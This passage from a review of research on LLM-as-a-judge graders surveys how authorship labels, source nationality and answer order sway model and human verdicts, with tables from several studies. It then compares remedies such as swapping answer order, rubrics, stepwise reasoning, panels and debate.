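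The wording of the label may have contributed to the effect. It described the constraints as those the grader had earlier chosen as the most useful, so a grader may have raised its score to stay consistent with that supposed choice. This would not explain why most graders also lowered their scores for another model's sets.

### From constraints to prose

Sets of constraints are unusual to grade and have no answer key, so labels may affect their scores more than they would in ordinary grading. The researchers therefore repeated the labelled stage with research proposals. Each of the ten models wrote three proposals on each of three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the graders, rewrote all 90 in a common style. The researchers then formed 85 pairs with similar blind scores and had the graders score each proposal from 1 to 10 under both labels.

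| Criterion | Effect of the "own" label |
|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |
| Overall | +0.20 |

The effect reappeared but was much smaller. It was 0.20 points (about 2% of this experiment's scoring range), compared with 0.43 points in the main experiment (about 7% of that experiment's range). The direction also depended on the criterion, as graders rated proposals labelled as their own more novel but less feasible. A general tendency to favour one's own work would not explain the lower feasibility scores.

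Even this test removed most differences in style. When grading ordinary prose, a model may discount a label that does not match the writing, as GPT-4 perhaps did with one of the two sets of news summaries. The experiment also left out questions with checkable answers, where a grader has firmer grounds for its verdict.

The label can matter in practice when a model improves its own drafts, because the prompt or conversation often makes clear that the model wrote them. Grading the draft in a separate request that does not mention its author would remove this cue, but the researchers note that nobody has yet shown this to reliably remove the bias.

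### Human, LLM and unknown authors

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six graders 100 pairs of answers from each of two datasets, ELI5, which contains simple explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and LitBench, which contains short pieces of creative writing. After each pair, the prompt labelled the supposed author of each answer, for example as "a human author" or "a large language model (LLM)". The researchers then swapped the labels without moving the answers.

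They used two measures:

- The verdict shift rate is, by their definition, the share of verdicts that change when the labels trade places. The figures they report, however, are net shifts. They take how often the grader chose the first answer when it carried one label, and subtract how often it chose that answer when it carried the other.
- The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the grader's explanations that mention the label.

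Suppose a grader chooses the first answer in 56 of 100 pairs when that answer is labelled "human", and in 50 when it is labelled "LLM". The net shift is 6 percentage points towards "human". At least six verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A constant position bias doesn't affect the net shift, because the answers stay in the same order.

The table shows the net shifts for the two graders tested with all three pairs of labels. A positive number means the grader favoured the label named first.

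| Dataset | Grader | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | GPT-4o | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| ELI5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| LitBench | GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| LitBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Both graders preferred human authors to LLMs, and LLMs to unknown sources. With 100 pairs per test, a shift of 2 to 4 points is only a few verdicts and could easily be chance. The main evidence for the ranking is that all twelve shifts point the same way. Other graders reacted more strongly on LitBench, where the "human" label gained 25 points over "LLM" with Claude 3 Haiku and 45 with Gemma-3-27B. Calling the author a human expert increased the effect. On ELI5, GPT-4o shifted 18 points towards an expert over an unknown source, compared with 7 for an ordinary human.

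The cue acknowledgment rate for these labels was zero for both graders in the table and never exceeded 2% across all six graders, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias.

A mention of the label would not have been good evidence of bias either. In a test where labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations on ELI5, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. When the labels gave a date, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points in favour of answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, but it never mentioned the date. The reliable check is to change the label and see whether the verdict changes.

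### When the author has a nationality

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested nationality labels on political and social questions. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination policy or the war in Ukraine. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0% to 100%.

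Four graders each rated 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The other nine attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the USA, to an LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of grader and author. Germani and Spitale take this as a sign that the models have similar views, despite their reputations as "woke" or "pro-Chinese". The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's agreement was 91.7% with its own statements but only 56.3% with Grok's.

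The label that disturbed this agreement most was "a person from China". It lowered DeepSeek's average by 6.2 percentage points across all topics, more than for any other grader, although DeepSeek is itself a Chinese model. On international politics the effects were larger:

| Grader | Change in agreement from no source to "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
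| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Grok wrote a statement arguing that Taiwan should be recognised as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not fit the American system.

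Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that the models are simply hostile to Chinese people. They suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and mark a statement down when it doesn't fit. The pattern across topics supports this. Agreement fell when a supposedly Chinese author defended Taiwan, Ukraine or press freedom, but they found no such fall on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the author was Chinese. If this explanation is right, the grader is judging whether such a person would make the statement instead of whether the statement is sound.

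Labels without a nationality had much smaller effects. Compared with no source, "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points for three graders and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. Three of the four also agreed less, on average, when told they had written the statement themselves, the opposite of the effect on story constraints. However, this task measured agreement with an opinion rather than quality, and agreement that starts near 95% has little room to rise.

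A press release on idw, a German science news service, recommends running the same request with and without a source and treating a changed result as a warning. It also recommends scoring evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately. Separate scores might keep a grader from judging whether the opinion suits the author. But the experiment varied only the attributed source, so it doesn't show how much this helps.

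### People under the same labels

Researchers usually check a grader against human judgments, so it matters whether labels sway people too. Three experiments gave people and models the same texts and labels, with different results.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that models were swayed more. They took 30 exercises from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style. The table shows how often the people and models chose GPT-4's version.

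| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Exchanged | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3 points. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models, so Queneau's fame was not the main cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased of the 13 models. On Cohen's h, a standard scale for comparing proportions, its shift was as large as a change from 16% to 84%, while the people's shift was as large as a change from 43% to 57%.

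The models' reasons changed along with their choices. One exercise retells the story in Cockney, a London dialect. The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials with correct labels and in 35 of 39 when it was labelled as human. They praised the phonetic spelling in the human version when the labels were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped.

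In a second experiment with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same grader explained its choice between the same two texts, once with the correct labels and once with the labels swapped. The grader's choice changed in 32.5% of the pairs. In 96% of those cases, at least one argument, such as the appeal to vocabulary or to the rules of the style, switched to supporting the other text. This happened in only about 1% of the cases where the choice stayed the same. The graders had to choose before explaining, so the explanations may simply have justified their choices.

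In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), forty people without medical training rated their trust in answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o. On a 5-point scale, answers labelled as human averaged 3.80 and those labelled as AI-generated averaged 3.67. All eight models tested also gave higher trust ratings to answers labelled as human. Yet both the people and the models rated the answers GPT-4o had actually written higher than the professionals' answers. For the people, this difference was 0.23 points, larger than the effect of the label.

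In eye tracking, people looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the label was "AI". The models' attention weights were denser on the label than on the answer. But a meaningless placeholder label drew the most attention, so attention to a label does not show that the model relies on it.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that people were swayed more. They showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice is right because it is traditional. Each person saw the same label on every comment, or no label, and rated how logical the comments were from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the comments with fallacies:

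| Label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 under every label, so a human label made people more forgiving of bad arguments but didn't raise their opinion of good ones. People who saw either of the last two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

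GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. No two labels produced significantly different ratings of logical accuracy, and the result held with other prompts. However, people were better than all three models at telling sound comments from fallacious ones when they saw no label, though worse than all three when the label was "human". The gap between people's average ratings for sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points without a label and about 0.5 with the "human" label, compared with 1.24 for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude.

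These experiments probably disagree partly because their tasks differ. A grader can find a fallacy in the text, but which imitation of Cockney is better is largely a matter of taste. Haverals and Martin also put opposite labels side by side and forced a choice, so even a slight preference could decide the result, whereas Nahar and colleagues had the models rate one comment at a time. Nahar and colleagues also used newer models, but newer models can still show label effects, as GPT-5.2 did in the health experiment.

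When human judgments are the standard, it therefore matters what label, if any, people saw when they gave them. Suppose a grader gives fallacious comments 2.4 whatever their label. It would match people who saw no label but look almost a point too harsh next to people who saw "human". Choosing or training graders to match the second group would reward them for sharing its bias. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may already have given models this bias, although their experiment does not trace its source. They recommend that models grade blind. People whose votes serve as the standard should do the same, as they do in Chatbot Arena.

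## Position bias in later graders, and how the remedies compare

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often changed their verdicts when researchers swapped the order of the answers in the Vicuna and MT-Bench experiments. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the swap test on a larger scale in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which shares only its main title with Soumik's paper. They collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 graders on answers by about 40 models. The answers covered the eight MT-Bench subjects and 14 tasks from DevBench, a software development benchmark. The graders compared each MT-Bench answer with one by Vicuna-13B, and each DevBench answer with one by a person.

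### Telling bias from chance

In a swap test, random verdicts can look like position bias. If a grader picks between two answers at random, its verdicts in the two orders will name different winners half the time, even though it favors neither position. Repeating the prompt with the answers in the same order reveals the randomness, because the verdicts will differ just as often.

Shi and colleagues therefore used three measures:

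- Repetition stability is the share of verdicts that match the most common one when the grader sees the same prompt three times, averaged over many prompts. Verdicts of A, A and B give a stability of two thirds.
- Position consistency is the consistency rate of a swap test, with a tie in both orders counted as consistent.
- Preference fairness shows which position the conflicts favour. It runs from −1, if every pair conflicts in favour of the first answer, to 1, if every pair conflicts in favour of the second.

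The formula for preference fairness looks complicated but simplifies. If p conflicts favour the first position and r favour the second, the score before scaling is:

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = r − p

The final score is the number of conflicts towards the second answer minus the number towards the first, divided by the number of pairs. For example, if 100 pairs produce 20 conflicts towards the second answer and 10 towards the first, the score is 0.10.

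Repetition stability also makes it possible to estimate how many conflicts chance alone would produce. If a grader gives its less common verdict on a prompt with probability q, its expected stability over three tries is 1 − q(1 − q), and two separate calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Without any position effect, therefore:

expected conflict rate = 2 × (1 − repetition stability)

The table applies this formula to some of the MT-Bench results.

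| Grader | Repetition stability | Conflicts expected by chance | Actual conflicts | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 8% | 30% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 12% | 25% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | 0.18 |

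Shi and colleagues concluded that the position bias of capable graders is not random variation. Most of the table fits this conclusion. GPT-4o is the clearest case: it almost never changed its verdict on a repeat, but changed it on 24% of pairs after a swap. However, chance could explain most of the conflicting verdicts from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. These estimates are rough because the researchers measured stability on a small sample of the pairs.

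Order can affect verdicts even when the score is near zero. GPT-4's verdicts conflicted 18% of the time, with about 10% favouring the second answer and 8% the first, so the two nearly cancel out in the average. The direction also changed with the task. On DevBench, GPT-4 leaned towards the first answer (−0.13), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost neutral on MT-Bench, leaned towards the second (0.22). Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell to 23%, with a score of 0.75. The paper contradicts itself about which benchmark allowed ties, so the format may account for some of these differences. Either way, a correction for position bias estimated on one task may be wrong for another.

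Adding a third answer made the graders less consistent. Four graders picked the best of three answers, which were shown in three orders so that each answer appeared once in each position. GPT-4o chose the same winner every time in 68% of cases, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 34%.

### Close answers again

Shi and colleagues found that the order of the answers mattered most when they were similar in quality, as in the 2023 experiments. They measured the quality gap as the distance between 50% and a model's win rate, counting ties and conflicts as half a win. The length of the question, answers or prompt had little effect on consistency.

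The result follows partly from this definition. If 60% of a model's comparisons end in conflict, its win rate must lie between 30% and 70%, so the gap can't exceed 20 points. Pairs with many conflicts therefore look close in quality even if they are not.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provides better evidence because it controlled who wrote the answers. For each of 650 questions, graders compared every pair among six answers. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The table shows how often swapping the order of the two answers changed the result.

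| Grader | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

Every grader had more conflicts on the hard pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than three times as many. This matters when a developer uses a grader to pick the best of several answers from one model, or to reward that model in training, because such answers tend to be close in quality.

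In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, the conflict rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The paper calls this position bias, but the graders saw each order only once, so the figures also include random variation. The researchers repeated the main test ten times with two Qwen models and got almost the same average each time. The averages are therefore reliable, but an average over 9,750 pairs would barely change even if a grader chose at random.

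Human judges had conflict rates of 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But different people judged the two orders, so these rates include ordinary disagreement between judges.

### Are stronger graders steadier?

Stronger graders are usually more consistent, but there are many exceptions. GPT-4 was more consistent on MT-Bench than its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-4B was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat.

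Zhou and colleagues tested for position bias on 500 pairs of answers in JudgeBiasBench, their benchmark of grading biases. They put the answer that people had preferred first, then moved it to second place and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. The last column is the accuracy multiplied by the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct.

| Grader | Correct with better answer first | Correct verdicts lost after the swap | Correct in both orders |
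|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 7.9% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 9.1% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 9.6% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 67.6% | 25.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 45.8% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.0% | 52.8% | 39% |

With the better answer first, GPT-3.5 looked more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-3.5 lost over half of its correct verdicts, while Claude lost about a tenth. The three steadiest graders all use extended reasoning, which may help. Newer models were not always steadier, though. Qwen3-8B lost more correct verdicts than Qwen2.5-7B.

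This test can miss a preference for the second answer, because a grader with that preference loses few correct verdicts when the better answer moves to second place. Zhang and colleagues found a strong preference of this kind when three graders compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. The graders could reply only with a letter for the better summary or a tie, and the researchers set the randomness of the graders' output to zero.

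| Grader | Pairs with conflicting verdicts | Chose first both times | Chose second both times | Other conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 91% of the pairs, and almost all of its clear choices between positions favoured the second summary. The fitted bias implies odds of about 110 to 1 that it would prefer the second of two equally good summaries, compared with about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

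These figures describe Claude Haiku 4.5 with a particular prompt and no chance to reason before choosing a letter. It might be more consistent if it could reason first. Still, the result shows that a 2026 user can't assume position bias has disappeared. None of these four studies tested the leading models of late 2026, but nearly half of Claude Sonnet 5's definite choices reversed in Yazan's study of the qualities models would like to improve in themselves.

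### Swapping, rubrics and reasoning compared

Soumik compared several remedies using the same five graders and the same pairs. The plain prompt asked for a verdict with a reason. The others were:

- swapping, with a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted
- a rubric, for which the grader scored each answer on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning
- step-by-step analysis before the verdict
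- a combination of all three

The table shows agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Grader | Plain | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
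| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Swapping alone helped every grader a little, but only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. The combination helped three graders more than swapping alone did, but did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It also made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, which costs about $0.015 per comparison to Flash's $0.001 or so.

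Swapping may have helped partly by producing more ties. With the plain prompt, four of the graders called far fewer ties than people did. Swapping raised their share of ties to between 13% and 21%. A grader could therefore agree with people more often without getting better at choosing winners, if its conflicting verdicts fell on pairs that people also found close.

The extra ties also show that order affected these graders, even though they had almost no position bias when the two answers were identical. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54 out of 400, so at least 42 verdicts depended on the order of the answers or on chance.

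Soumik repeated the comparison on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has misleading surface appeal.

| Grader | Plain | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
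| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Swapping lowered every grader's score on LLMBar, and Soumik advises against it for such data. But if a grader's verdicts in the two orders conflict, they count as a tie, which is always wrong because no pair in LLMBar is a tie. Under this rule, swapping can lower a score but never raise it. GPT-4o's drop of 11 points shows how many of its correct verdicts depended on order or chance, and is not evidence that reading both orders made it a worse grader.

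On data without ties, averaging the scores or probabilities from the two orders, or sending conflicts to another grader, would make more sense. Step-by-step analysis needs only one call and gave the best or equal-best result for four of the five graders on LLMBar. Claude Sonnet 4's gain probably came partly from giving fewer ties. On MT-Bench, ties fell from 24% to 4% of its verdicts when it analysed the answers first.

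A grader can also be inconsistent because it applies different standards to different pairs of answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested having the grader write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, which reduced conflicts by 16.1%. The open model gpt-oss-120b also became more consistent at higher reasoning effort.

Grading each answer separately avoids the order problem but may give a different result than comparing them directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores matched its pairwise verdict on 68.5% of easy pairs but only 32.5% of hard pairs. Close answers may often get equal scores, which would explain some of the mismatch, and the comparison doesn't show which method was right.

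### Training graders on swapped examples

JudgeLM-7B, the grader trained on swapped examples in *JudgeLM*, still lost 31.5% of its correct verdicts in the position test by Zhou and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no special training as a grader, lost about the same share, but the two graders come from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of swapped examples. JudgeLM-7B was also correct only 51.6% of the time when the better answer came first, barely better than guessing, so its training did not make it reliable.

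Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which a misleading cue favours the worse answer. For position bias, they put the worse answer first. Averaged over all twelve kinds of cue, the share of correct verdicts lost to the cue fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these examples reduced it only to 20.7%.

However, the trained grader may have learned to count the cues against an answer instead of ignoring them. It was correct 72.1% of the time on the original pairs and 77.4% of the time when a cue favoured the wrong answer, whereas a grader that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate on both. The cue always accompanied the worse answer in training, so a grader could do well by penalising any answer that had it. For position, that would mean learning to favour the second answer. The published averages don't show whether this happened, and checking would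 require a test that counts conflicts in both directions.

Other specialised graders have had mixed results. On the hard pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, training reduced M-Prometheus-7B's conflict rate from 81.5% to 52.8%, but JudgeLRM-3B had a higher rate than the model it was based on, 75.7% against 68.7%. After training, M-Prometheus-7B's rate was still more than twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training.

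### Panels and debates

A panel combines the verdicts of several graders, so one grader's errors may cancel another's. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared each of two three-model panels with its most consistent member.

| Panel | Pairs | Best single grader | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B | Easy | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| The same | Hard | 25.0% | 24.5% |
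| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Easy | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| The same | Hard | 41.5% | 40.0% |

Both panels had slightly fewer conflicts than their best member, but they needed three times as many calls. The weaker panel was still much less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so choosing a better grader helped far more than combining weak ones.

A panel can cancel position bias only if its members lean in different directions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that opposing biases cancel when different graders work together, but all three of their graders leaned towards the second summary, so a panel of those three that saw only one order would too. Graders from the same family may also make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o agreed on more than 70% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while GPT-3.5 disagreed with them on about 40%.

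Letting graders debate usually raised the conflict rate. The researchers gave copies of one model different roles, such as critic and scientist, and had them discuss each pair. For Qwen3-4B, the conflict rate rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the way the copies exchanged arguments did not help.

Debate appeared to help Qwen3-30B on hard pairs, where the conflict rate fell from 64.9% to 51.8%. But the same model's rate was only 41.3% in the paper's main test, so the apparent improvement may come from an unusually poor baseline.

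### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is a useful sign of quality when comparing graders. Across the 13 general-purpose models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, those that gave more conflicting verdicts tended to make more errors on questions with known preferences (rank correlation 0.89). If one answer in a pair is better, a grader that contradicts itself on that pair must be wrong at least once.

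But a grader can give the same wrong verdict in both orders. Soumik showed five graders two versions of the same content, one with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders.

| Grader | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
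| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

On ten mathematics and reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Markdown version every time, whichever position it was in, so they would have appeared perfectly consistent in a swap test. Across all topics, counting verdicts that changed with the order as ties changed the preference for Markdown by at most 0.06. Step-by-step analysis helped more, reducing Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49.

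Some of this preference may be reasonable, since formatting can make a technical answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to settle how much readers value formatting, but the gap suggests that these graders overvalue it.

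Auto-J-13B, a specialised grader in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, lost only 15.5% of its correct verdicts when the answers changed places, about half as many as JudgeLM-7B. But it lost 73.8% when the worse answer was made longer and 75.1% when the worse answer gained specific-sounding details. Testing it only by swapping the answers would have missed these much larger weaknesses.

### Repeating the 2023 experiments

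Repeating the 2023 experiments exactly is no longer practical, because OpenAI scheduled several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for removal from its API in October 2026. The GPT-3.5 version that Wang and colleagues used is even older. Researchers can run the same prompts on a newer OpenAI model, but a different result would not show that the original finding was wrong.

Some differences between old results remain unexplained. GPT-3.5's verdicts conflicted on 83% of the Vicuna–ChatGPT pairs but on only 30% of the pairs that Shi and colleagues used. The prompts and answers differed, and the model version may have too. Separating these causes would require running the old versions on both sets of pairs.

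Newer studies can have the same problem. Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini graders under general names, which the provider can later assign to a different version. But Soumik released every verdict, so others can check the calculations without the models. Researchers have likewise reanalysed the published MT-Bench votes, although stored verdicts can't show how GPT-4 would have responded to a new prompt or another order. Graders with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.3 70B, avoid this limitation if researchers keep a copy of the exact version and record the prompt and settings.
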